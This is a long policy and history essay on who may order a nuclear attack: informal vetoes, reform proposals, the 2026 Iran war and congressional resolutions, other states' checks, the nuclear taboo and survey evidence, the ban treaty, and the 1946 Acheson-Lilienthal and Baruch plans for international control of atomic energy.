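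The usual historical example is James Schlesinger, the defense secretary in 1974. According to Green, President Nixon was drinking heavily during the Watergate scandal, and Schlesinger told commanders to check with him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before carrying out a nuclear order. The story comes mostly from Schlesinger's own later account, and no written order has been found. Even if the story is true, nobody knows whether the commanders would have checked first, because Nixon never gave such an order. Schlesinger was also giving himself a veto he had no legal right to, so this safeguard relied on his good intentions, and a secretary with bad intentions could do the same.

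The air force did not want launch officers to exercise their own judgement. In 1973 Harold Hering, a major training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him. Wellerstein thinks most people would agree that a junior officer in a silo should not judge whether the president is sane, whatever they think of Hering's treatment, but that leaves open who should.

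Senators put that question to three witnesses on 14 November 2017. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, said that officers would not carry out an illegal order, and that he would have raised his concerns if he thought an order was illegal. When a senator asked what would happen if the president insisted, he said he did not know. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, pointed out that the president could replace a commander or defense secretary who resisted. The testimony did not reassure Wellerstein, because it suggested to him that the military saw the matter as a narrow question about the laws of armed conflict and had no formal procedure for dealing with an insistent president.

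Those laws forbid attacks that target civilians or would harm them out of proportion to the military gain. But the government already considers its nuclear war plans consistent with these laws, so an officer ordered to carry out one of those plans has little reason to call the order illegal, especially during a war.

In January 2021, two days after the attack on the Capitol, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, phoned General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask what would stop President Trump from ordering a nuclear strike. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report in their book *Peril* (2021) that Milley then gathered senior officers from the military's command centre, went over the launch procedure and told them that he was part of it. Milley later testified that he had not tried to change the process or insert himself into the chain of command, and that he was in the chain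 of communication as an adviser.

Milley said he reminded people of a rule that lets the chairman speak but gives him no power to refuse. The reminder could still help, since a conversation takes time and a president may calm down. It could also do harm if officers who had been told to wait for the chairman hesitated over a proper order during an attack.

Officers would probably resist an order to attack if there were no crisis, but they are much less likely to resist during one, which is when a president is most likely to give the order. Wellerstein asks those who trust in this informal veto why they do not make it official. He argues that anyone uneasy about giving generals a legal veto over an elected president should also be uneasy about depending on an illegal one.

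### Three ways to require someone else's agreement

Reformers have mostly left retaliation alone and tried to restrict first use, meaning a nuclear attack on an enemy that has not used nuclear weapons. The best-known proposal is a bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, introduced in 2017 and since reintroduced as H.R. 669 and S. 192. It would forbid first use unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. In 1975 Jeremy Stone, president of the Federation of American Scientists, had proposed a quicker procedure that required approval from a majority of a committee of congressional leaders.

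Congress can act quickly. It declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and authorised force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even at that speed, getting its permission would take a day at best, and the debate would warn the enemy. Wellerstein thinks that asking for permission could set off an international crisis, and that nobody backing these bills expects Congress to give it. In practice, the bills would amount to a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Green objects that this would rule out destroying North Korean missiles that were about to be launched.

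Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed requiring the defense secretary to certify that a nuclear order was genuine, and the attorney general to certify that it was lawful and within the president's authority. This could take minutes if both were available. But the president appoints and can dismiss both of them, and neither would have to certify that the attack was a good idea.

Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter would require the president to get the consent of the next two people in the line of succession, usually the vice president and the House speaker, to order an attack. If neither could be reached in reasonable time, the president would decide alone. These two are more likely than cabinet members to disagree with the president, because the president can't dismiss them and the speaker may belong to the other party.

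Lewis and Tertrais doubt that Congress should insert itself into the decision to order an attack. They think it could try to compel the president to hear from the vice president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs when there is time, though none of them would have a veto.

| Reform | What it could stop | What it would miss | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of Congress before first use (Markey and Lieu) | First use in peacetime, a crisis or a conventional war | Retaliation, even for a false alarm or a minor attack | A day or more |
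| Cabinet certificates (Betts and Waxman) | Orders that are fake or plainly illegal | Legal but unwise orders | Minutes, or longer if the law is unclear |
| Consent of two successors (Gronlund, Wright and Fetter) | Any order that one of them opposes | Mistakes all three share, or cases where the others are out of reach | Minutes |
| Compulsory advice (Lewis and Tertrais) | Hasty or uninformed orders | A president who has made up his mind | Minutes |

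The false alarm in the first row matters because the Markey–Lieu bill lets the president determine whether an enemy has launched a nuclear strike. A president who believed a faulty warning could respond at once. Wellerstein raises other cases, such as a terrorist bomb or a single missile that fails in flight, where it is unclear whether the president would be free to retaliate as he liked.

Of the four, only the two-successor rule would let someone else block both an unwise first strike and an unwise order to retaliate, and it takes much less time than a vote. It looks like the best option in theory, but its value depends on whether the vice president and the speaker would be reachable and properly briefed. Small groups are also prone to groupthink.

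It is also unsettled whether Congress may impose any of these checks. Congress controls funding and can declare war, while the president commands the armed forces. The Congressional Research Service published papers on the question around the time of the 2017 hearing, and the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* describes it as unresolved.

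### The war with Iran

The 2026 war with Iran has tested how far Congress can restrain a president who is already fighting. Congress had not authorised the war, which began on 28 February with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them, but the war continued past that deadline.

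In June both houses voted to end American involvement, the House by 215 to 208 and the Senate by 50 to 48. No such measure had passed both chambers before, and *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (CBS News, 2026) called it symbolic. It was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. The 1973 law allows Congress to order troops home this way, but the Supreme Court ruled in an unrelated 1983 case, *INS v. Chadha*, that Congress cannot bind the executive without giving the president a chance to veto. *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026) argues that such resolutions may still have legal effects even if they lack the force of law.

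The votes in Congress did not stop the fighting. Within days of the Senate vote, Iran and the United States exchanged several rounds of strikes, then agreed to halt them on 28 June, as The Straits Times' *Iran, US agree to halt attacks and renew talks* (2026) reports. The war then escalated again. The House passed a second resolution in July and a third in September, but the Senate rejected similar ones, the last by 49 votes to 50.

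A law would bind the president, but he can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Finucane and Bridgeman (2026), in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, point out that this reverses the Constitution's scheme, because Congress now needs a supermajority to stop a war when a majority was supposed to be necessary to start one. They favour automatically cutting off money, without a further vote, for any war that Congress has not approved.

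Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, but Anderson (2026) calculates in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that they will still be unable to overcome a filibuster or a veto on their own. On 1 December, three Democratic senators announced an amendment to deny money for any use of force against Iran until Congress authorises the war, with exceptions for defence against attack and a few other purposes (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Duckworth, Kaine, Merkley Announce New Amendment to Cut Off Funding*, 2026). By 7 December, talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, and the United States was blockading Iran's ports (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026).

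On 7 April, during the war with Iran, Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back" unless Iran gave in. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2026) took this and remarks by Vice President Vance as hints at nuclear use, and called on Congress to intervene. In May, *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) appealed to senior officials as well as Congress. By the start of November, more than 200 organisations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*). A week later, Trump called renewed American attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in negotiations (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). The United States has not used nuclear weapons in the war, but Congress has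 not passed a law against doing so.

The votes are poor evidence about the Markey–Lieu bill because they were attempts to stop something that was already happening. The bill would forbid a nuclear first strike until Congress authorized it, much as Truman's order of 10 August 1945 forbade further atomic bombings without his approval. It would also give officers a much clearer reason to refuse an order than the laws of armed conflict do. The war does show that time limits and funding bans work better against long campaigns than against single orders. A nuclear attack could be over within an hour, long before a 60-day limit expired, and it would use weapons that Congress paid for years ago.

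### What other nuclear states do

Few researchers have compared how the nine nuclear states check the person who can order an attack. Lewis and Tertrais write that almost nothing on the subject had appeared since a 1975 report to the House of Representatives. Much of what follows is informed guesswork, mainly from Wellerstein's essay.

| State | Who is believed to decide | Second consent? |
|---|---|---|
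| United States | President | No |
| Britain | Prime minister | No |
| France | President | Perhaps: a senior officer on the president's staff may hold half the codes |
| Russia | President, defence minister and chief of the general staff | Probably two of the three |
| China | Heads of two committees | On paper, but one man heads both |
| India | Prime minister, as head of a political council | Unclear |
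| Pakistan | Prime minister, as head of a national authority | Unclear |
| Israel | Prime minister and defence minister | Reportedly yes |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | No sign of one |

Experts describe Russia's system differently. In Wellerstein's account, Russia requires two "votes", but he does not know whether the president's must be one of them. Lewis and Tertrais group Russia with France and the United States as countries where the decision is thought of as one person's. Part of the difference may be that Lewis and Tertrais mean only the authority to order use, whereas nearly every state divides the physical ability to launch among several people.

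When Wellerstein wrote in 2019, North Korea had published nothing authoritative about who could order a nuclear attack. A law it passed in 2022 gives Kim the power to make all decisions about nuclear weapons, but also provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. An enemy who killed Kim to prevent a war might therefore trigger a nuclear strike.

Requiring two officeholders to agree to an attack is a check only if different people hold the offices. China requires the heads of two committees to agree, but Xi Jinping heads both. Israeli prime ministers have often served as their own defence ministers, but when they do, responsibility for the second approval reportedly passes to another minister.

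### Promises to keep a human in control

Several nuclear states have also promised that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these promises. In its 2022 policy review, the Biden administration committed to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". The Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in May 2026, promising to retain a human in the loop "in all cases".

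In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's arms control white paper of November 2025 calls more generally for human beings to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions".

The American promise is broader than the joint one because it also covers the information that reaches the president. The sentence Biden and Xi agreed on covers only the decision, so a leader who ordered an attack because software had wrongly reported an incoming one would not be breaking it. None of these statements requires a second person. The nuclear states have no agreed definition of human control, and the major ones are not holding talks on how to enforce it.

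## The norm against using nuclear weapons

American law has never required a president to get anyone's consent before ordering a nuclear attack, yet no president or leader of any other nuclear state has ordered one since 1945. Many scholars partly credit an unwritten norm. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) defines the taboo as the belief that nuclear weapons must not be used, and distinguishes it from the record of non-use since 1945. That record cannot by itself prove that the taboo exists, because states might have held back for other reasons.

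A leader's own horror of the bomb, such as Truman's after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, is a good intention, so the norm counts as a safeguard here only if it also restrains leaders who don't feel that horror.

### How a norm can restrain an unwilling leader

Most simply, the norm can deter a president who sees nothing wrong with nuclear weapons because he may still expect to lose allies, votes or his country's good name if he uses one. It can also affect him through his staff, since advisers who expect him or his colleagues to reject a nuclear option have little reason to work it out in detail. If this goes on long enough, the option may not come up at all.

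Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, ran into the second of these obstacles during the Vietnam War. In 1965 he described hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosion above the battlefield would propel metal projectiles, so the target would suffer only conventional effects. In another, the explosion would happen in the United States. The planners opposed them all. Cohen concluded that the type of nuclear explosive and where it went off made no difference to them. He later wrote that anyone in the Pentagon caught thinking seriously about nuclear weapons for Vietnam "would find his neck in the wringer".

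*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) describes a "bright line" that came to separate all nuclear weapons from all other weapons, which makes a breach easy to recognise. People could have drawn the line between large bombs and small ones, or between attacks on cities and attacks on armies. Several American leaders in the 1950s expected small nuclear weapons to become ordinary.

### Korea, Vietnam and Iraq

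Tannenwald examined three wars in which the United States fought an enemy that had no nuclear weapons. She searched the records for "taboo talk". If only material factors mattered, officials would have discussed targets, stockpiles and the risk of a wider war. If a norm mattered too, some would have mentioned breaking it as a disadvantage, or said that using the bomb was simply wrong.

During the Korean War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that he had too few bombs to spare from the defence of Europe, that Korea offered few useful targets, and that an indecisive atomic attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. A State Department official warned in November 1950 that the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Later that month, Truman let slip at a press conference that using the bomb was under consideration, and the British prime minister,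 Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. Even so, in April 1951 the new commander in Korea, Matthew Ridgway, was authorised to respond to a major air attack from outside Korea with atomic weapons.

The norm may have partly shaped the military objections. Officers tended to find good targets in Korea if they wanted to use the bomb and none if they opposed it. Tannenwald also suspects that Truman's dislike of the weapon had slowed preparations for using it on a battlefield. But she admits that the same record can be read either way.

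Eisenhower is a better test of the norm, because he regarded the bomb as "simply another weapon in our arsenal". On 31 March 1953 he agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that "somehow or other the tabu" around atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted at the same meeting that, given world opinion, "we could not use an A-bomb". That remark, which the government kept secret until 1996, is probably the best single piece of evidence for the norm, because both men resented it and had no reason to exaggerate its strength in private.

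But the norm did not stop Eisenhower's administration from planning to use nuclear weapons. Within two months the National Security Council had approved a plan to attack China, including with atomic weapons, if the peace talks collapsed. The Chinese accepted terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald thinks the norm kept the administration from using the bomb casually and bought time for the talks. That seems fair, but Eisenhower might well have gone ahead with the attack if the talks had failed.

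The Vietnam War is harder to explain without a norm, because the United States lost it without using its nuclear weapons. American forces could have used them against many ports, bridges and airfields. Former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy later thought that such attacks might have killed fewer people than the war did. He also said that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation played little part in the decision not to use them, although officials worried about drawing China into the fighting. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, both thought using the bomb would be morally wrong. In 1968, General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options for relieving the besieged base at Khe Sanh, but officials in Washington shut the group down because they feared a leak.

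Richard Nixon's case shows more about how the norm affects a leader without good intentions than the cases of McNamara and Rusk, who had good intentions of their own. Nixon wrote that he had considered a "knockout blow" against North Vietnam, either by bombing its dikes or by using nuclear weapons, and had rejected both because of the uproar they would cause. In 1969 his staff drew up Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks that might have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after huge anti-war protests that October. Tannenwald sees little reason to think Nixon would have held back if he could have used the weapons secretly.

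This suggests that other people's opinions can restrain a president with few scruples. But the protesters were marching against the whole war, and Nixon put using nuclear weapons in the same category as bombing dikes. His decision is therefore good evidence that public anger restrained him, but weaker evidence of a norm specifically against using nuclear weapons.

By the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders hardly discussed using nuclear weapons. When Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked about it, General Colin Powell answered, "Let's not even think about nukes." President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 that he would not retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones, though his government kept hinting to Iraq that he might. Tannenwald accepts that Bush didn't need nuclear weapons because his conventional forces were overwhelming, but argues that the United States built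 up such forces partly because nuclear weapons had become so hard to use.

She also points out that the norm may make other ways of killing look acceptable by comparison. The bombing of Iraq's electricity and water systems indirectly killed large numbers of civilians through disease and lack of clean water, food and medical care, but it attracted much less objection than one small nuclear weapon would have.

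### Explanations that need less of a norm, or none

*The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Paul, 2009) attributes restraint to a tradition, which is weaker than a taboo. Nuclear states have kept the tradition because they agree that using the weapons would be catastrophic for humanity, the environment and the user's reputation. A strict taboo would forbid even discussing nuclear use, but nuclear states write war plans and sometimes make threats. According to the Stimson Center, a tradition depends on precedent and reciprocity, so leaders hold back for fear of what others will do later, whether or not they think nuclear use is wrong.

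The non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 could also be explained without a norm. Leaders may have feared retaliation, nuclear weapons may have been poorly suited to the wars that states fought, or the world may have been lucky.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | A fact that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Restraint only where someone could retaliate | Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982 |
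| Little military use | Restraint only where there were no good targets or better weapons were available | Vietnam had many suitable targets |
| Luck | Leaders ready to attack until events intervene | Bush ruled out nuclear use before the Gulf War began |
| Tradition | Worry about reputation and precedent | Officials in 1953 hardly mentioned precedent |
| Taboo | Refusal on principle, even when use would be cheap and secret | Eisenhower approved a plan for nuclear use |

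None of these facts is decisive, since a state can have several reasons for restraint and different reasons in different wars. Britain had little military use for a nuclear weapon in 1982. The best test would be a war in which nuclear weapons were clearly useful, nobody could retaliate, and the leader could hide having used them. A leader who still refused would be acting on principle, while one who refused only because he expected to be exposed would fit Paul's account better. No war has met all these conditions, and governments keep many of the relevant records secret.

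The American records support the claim that the norm made it harder for Eisenhower, and probably for Nixon, to use nuclear weapons, but not the stronger claim that presidents found using them unthinkable, at least before 1991. Tannenwald calls the norm "not (yet) a fully robust" one and notes that the United States, as an open democracy, may be an easy case. There is much less evidence about how the norm affects leaders who do not have to worry about voters or newspapers.

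It matters which account is right, because a restraint based on precedent might not survive its first breach. *How Durable Is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo* compares the nuclear norm with the norm against strategic bombing, which gave way during the Second World War, and concludes that it is much more fragile than most analysts think.

### What people tell survey researchers

The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that 85% of Americans approved of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki just after the war, but only 45% did in 2015. The decline suggested that Americans were turning against nuclear weapons, but approving of a past attack is different from wanting one now, so researchers began asking people what they would decide in hypothetical situations.

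In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked a sample of Americans whether they would prefer a nuclear or a conventional strike on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory, and varied each strike's chance of success. When the chances were equal, only about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. Most of those who opposed a nuclear strike seemed to fear that other states would follow the example and use nuclear weapons against America or its allies. That reasoning is closer to Paul's tradition of non-use than to a taboo.

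Two of the same researchers then recreated the choice of 1945 in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017). They wrote a fictional news story in which Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to march on Tehran, which would probably kill 20,000 Americans, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to end the war. The polling firm YouGov gave the survey to a representative sample of 620 Americans in July 2015, according to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes* and Stanford News (2017).

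About 60% of respondents approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, a figure that Sagan repeated in a Harvard lecture covered by Zhang (2017). Approval was about the same when the civilian death toll rose to two million, but slightly under half said they would prefer that the president choose the bomb in that case.

In 2022 Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found substantial public support for nuclear use in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Schwartz (2024) tested an assumption, found in a 1950 American policy paper, that foreigners would condemn an American nuclear attack more than Americans would. He ran experiments in the United States and India, varying the country that carried out the attack. He reported in Lawfare that between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use, and that support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out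 the attack than when their own did. None of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of online experiments, begun in 2019, that used variations of the Iran story. It examines how mental biases can make nuclear use more likely. One of them is psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less about each death as the number of deaths grows. It also looks at the effects of political identity, gender and a leaning towards punishment. It concludes that attitudes depend heavily on context and on the person, so it would be unwise to assume that leaders will avoid nuclear weapons in a deep crisis.

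### From the public to the president

These surveys are strong evidence against the idea that most Americans find nuclear use unthinkable, but much weaker evidence about what a president would do. The respondents had a few minutes, two options and no responsibility for the result, and nobody in the scenario argued with them. Washington Monthly points out that the fictional Joint Chiefs gave no opinion, whereas real foreign policy experts would probably object as soon as anyone seriously suggested such an attack. Sagan warned against applying the results directly to North Korea, which can retaliate.

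Officials may also think differently from the public. In a 2018 article, the political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of old American wargames and found that the officials and officers who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Wargames are hypothetical too, but the players were closer than the public to the people who would advise a leader on using the weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* calls the evidence that norms have limited influence on public attitudes "impressive, if contested", but argues that theoretical flaws in the survey research limit what it can predict.

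The surveys weaken the case for one of the mechanisms Tannenwald describes. If most voters would approve of a nuclear attack that saved American soldiers, a president who ordered one might face less opposition at home than Eisenhower and Nixon feared. Schwartz's results suggest that he might also overestimate the anger abroad. Still, expecting a severe backlash will restrain a leader even if that expectation is wrong. The norm is therefore useful but vulnerable, since a president could stop expecting a backlash. Trump's threat in April 2026 to destroy Iran's civilisation suggests that fear of condemnation no longer reliably prevents even hints of nuclear use.

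### Turning the norm into law

According to Tannenwald, most of the pressure to stigmatise the bomb came from protest movements, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons, while American governments resisted any ban on its use. The law remained unclear. In 1996 the World Court advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether this held when a state's survival was at stake.

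The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons makes no such exception. States adopted it in 2017, and it came into force in 2021. It bans developing, testing, producing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) lists 75 member states and another 26 that have signed but not yet ratified the treaty. Together they are a majority of the world's countries.

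Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that none of the nine nuclear states has joined the treaty, and neither have the allies that rely on American nuclear protection, including the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so this one mainly prohibits nuclear use by countries that have no nuclear weapons.

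The members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons use and testing, but did not settle how to fund it in the long run, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

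Supporters hope that the treaty will make using nuclear weapons more politically damaging, even for states that reject the treaty. This may happen, since the norm itself grew despite American opposition. But nobody has shown that the treaty has changed a nuclear state's plans. It would probably have the most effect if America's allies joined. Attlee's alarm in 1950 mattered in Washington because the United States needed Britain's support, and a president today has less reason to worry about a country whose help he does not need.

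## Putting atomic energy under international ownership

A treaty that bans nuclear weapons still leaves each country in charge of its own uranium, reactors and laboratories, so other countries must trust its government or keep checking on it. Early in 1946, five Americans proposed transferring all the dangerous work from national governments to an international body.

The State Department needed a plan for the new United Nations commission on atomic energy. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked a board of consultants to draft one, which took them about seven weeks. The chairman was David Lilienthal, who would later head the American Atomic Energy Commission. The other members were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard,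 Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explains that the board had expected to list some options and recommend none. The members instead agreed unanimously on a single plan, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

### Why inspectors would not be enough

The board first considered the idea most people had, that countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. It gave this up because much of the work that leads to a power station also leads to a bomb. An inspector at a uranium mine or a plutonium reactor might see nothing illegal, and would have to work out what the owner meant to do with the product. A government that doubted its neighbours' intentions would also have a strong reason to start its own secret project, so suspicion could wreck the agreement even if everyone had signed it honestly.

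The practical difficulties were bad too. By one estimate, a single plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The board thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone. It also doubted that able people would want such a dreary job, and expected a pure police force to fall behind the science, since nobody can look intelligently for a factory whose principle of operation he has never heard of. The board still wanted inspection, but only as one part of a system that gave inspectors much less to do. (The IAEA later took on inspections of national programmes anyway.)

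### What the Authority would own

The board proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would control the world's uranium and thorium and carry out every dangerous activity itself. The board considered an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of the main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, or building the weapon.

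| Dangerous: for the Authority alone | Safe: open to countries and companies under licence |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry |
| Enriching uranium in the isotope 235 | Running small research reactors on "denatured" fuel |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Running power reactors on denatured fuel, with some supervision |
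| Research on atomic explosives | Other atomic research |

If any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to judge each country's purposes. Under international ownership they don't have to, because any mine not run by the Authority is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. The board called such a mine a "red light". The idea depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and on rich ores occurring in relatively few places. Thorium can also be made into bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process.

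The Authority would also do research, even on bombs, so that its staff would recognise a new way of making a weapon. The board expected research to attract better people than police work would, and thought that an engineer who visited a national reactor to give advice would learn more than a formal inspector would.

The board wrote that safety in the licensed activities would be "no longer dependent on the motivation of the operators". It added that this was possible only because the Authority would do the dangerous work, which no design could make safe regardless of who did it. The plan therefore moved much of the need for good intentions from national governments to the Authority's staff. To address this, the board proposed recruiting staff from many countries and having a United Nations body oversee them.

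A government could also seize the plants on its territory. The board did not think guards could prevent this, so it wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world, leaving other countries with similar ones to take over. As a last resort, those countries could then enter a new arms race with warning and from a fairly equal start.

### The trouble with denaturing

The board wanted to leave countries as much freedom as it safely could, so it relied heavily on denaturing. Denaturing means mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element, which spoils it as an explosive but not as reactor fuel. The isotopes are chemically identical, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. The Authority would lease out only denatured fuel. A country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might then need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

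This was too hopeful, and the public took it to promise even more than the board had. On 9 April, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, issued a correction, which appears in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety, and that some denatured materials would still make a bomb, though a much weaker one. Building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but a country that already had such a plant might need only months. The long warning therefore depended on nobody having a hidden separation plant, so someone would have to search for them.

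Mixing uranium-235 with enough uranium-238 denatures it, making it useless for a bomb until someone enriches it again. Plutonium was the real problem, because the isotopes that build up alongside it in a reactor make a bomb harder to design but do not prevent one. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these negotiations written with AI in mind, go further and say that denaturing is not technically possible, which is too strong for uranium.

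How much the Authority would have to run depended on how well denaturing worked. The board calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor making its fuel. So even if denaturing worked perfectly, about half of all atomic power would be an international monopoly. Without safe plutonium fuel, the share would have to be larger.

### What Baruch changed

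Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the UN commission. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own, and trusted Baruch to defend American interests. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead".

Baruch kept the Authority but added punishment. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of offences ranging from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. Under the UN Charter, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto any penalty, and Baruch wanted to remove that veto for violations of this agreement. He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months,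 or sooner if it had prepared secretly, so there would be no time for a long debate.

Baruch also specified when the United States would stop making bombs, which Acheson's committee had deliberately left open. He said it would stop, and dispose of the bombs it had, only once the control system was working effectively and punishments were in place.

Zaidi and Dafoe add that he shifted mining and refining from the Authority to private industry. His speech is vaguer. He proposed to bring uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion" but let the form of control vary with the deposit.

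The speech went down well in public. In private, many delegates criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

### The Soviet answer

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy their existing bombs within three months of it taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. Two UN committees, one to exchange scientific information and one to make sure countries kept the agreement, would work under the Security Council, where the veto would remain.

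In reply, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, listed earlier bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells (Papers Past, *Soviet's Proposal*). At the end of July, Gromyko said that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators after all. But he also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that the only guarantee was cooperation among nations (N.Z. Press Association, *Atomic Energy Control*).

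The Soviet position on inspection shifted slightly in the six months after Baruch's speech, although according to Atomic Archive neither side "budged an inch". On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its position was weak because it gave the impression of opposing all verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and on 9 November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes these exchanges from Stalin's own files, and cautions that they do not prove he wanted an agreement.

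At the end of December, ten members of the UN commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Truman called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". But the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947. The commission admitted a stalemate in its third report, in May 1948. That November, draft instructions for Soviet negotiators still treated production quotas as useless without a ban on the weapons. The talks stopped in November 1949, about three months after the first Soviet test.

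### Who goes first?

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but they disagreed about what each should give up first. The order matters a great deal if an agreement may collapse halfway.

The American army had discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946, and officials were relying on the bomb to make up for the missing troops, according to Wu (1972) in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs in return for a promise it had no good way to check. Baruch was unwilling to gamble on Soviet good faith, as Stimson had been willing to do in September 1945.

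The American plan looked just as lopsided to Moscow. One of the Authority's first jobs would be to survey the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its deposits while the United States kept its bombs and could go on making more. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Americans could back out partway through without losing much.

The table sets out what each country would have if the process broke down at different points.

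| Point of collapse | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| After the uranium survey (Baruch) | Bombs, plants and expertise, plus knowledge of Soviet ores | Some American theory |
| After the Authority takes over existing plants, but before it builds others (Baruch) | Bombs, expertise and plants it could seize back | No lawful programme of its own |
| After the bombs are gone and plants are spread across countries (Baruch) | Plants on its soil and the most experience | Similar plants on its soil |
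| After the bombs are destroyed, but before inspection works (Gromyko) | No bombs, but the plants and expertise to make more | A large army and perhaps a secret bomb project |

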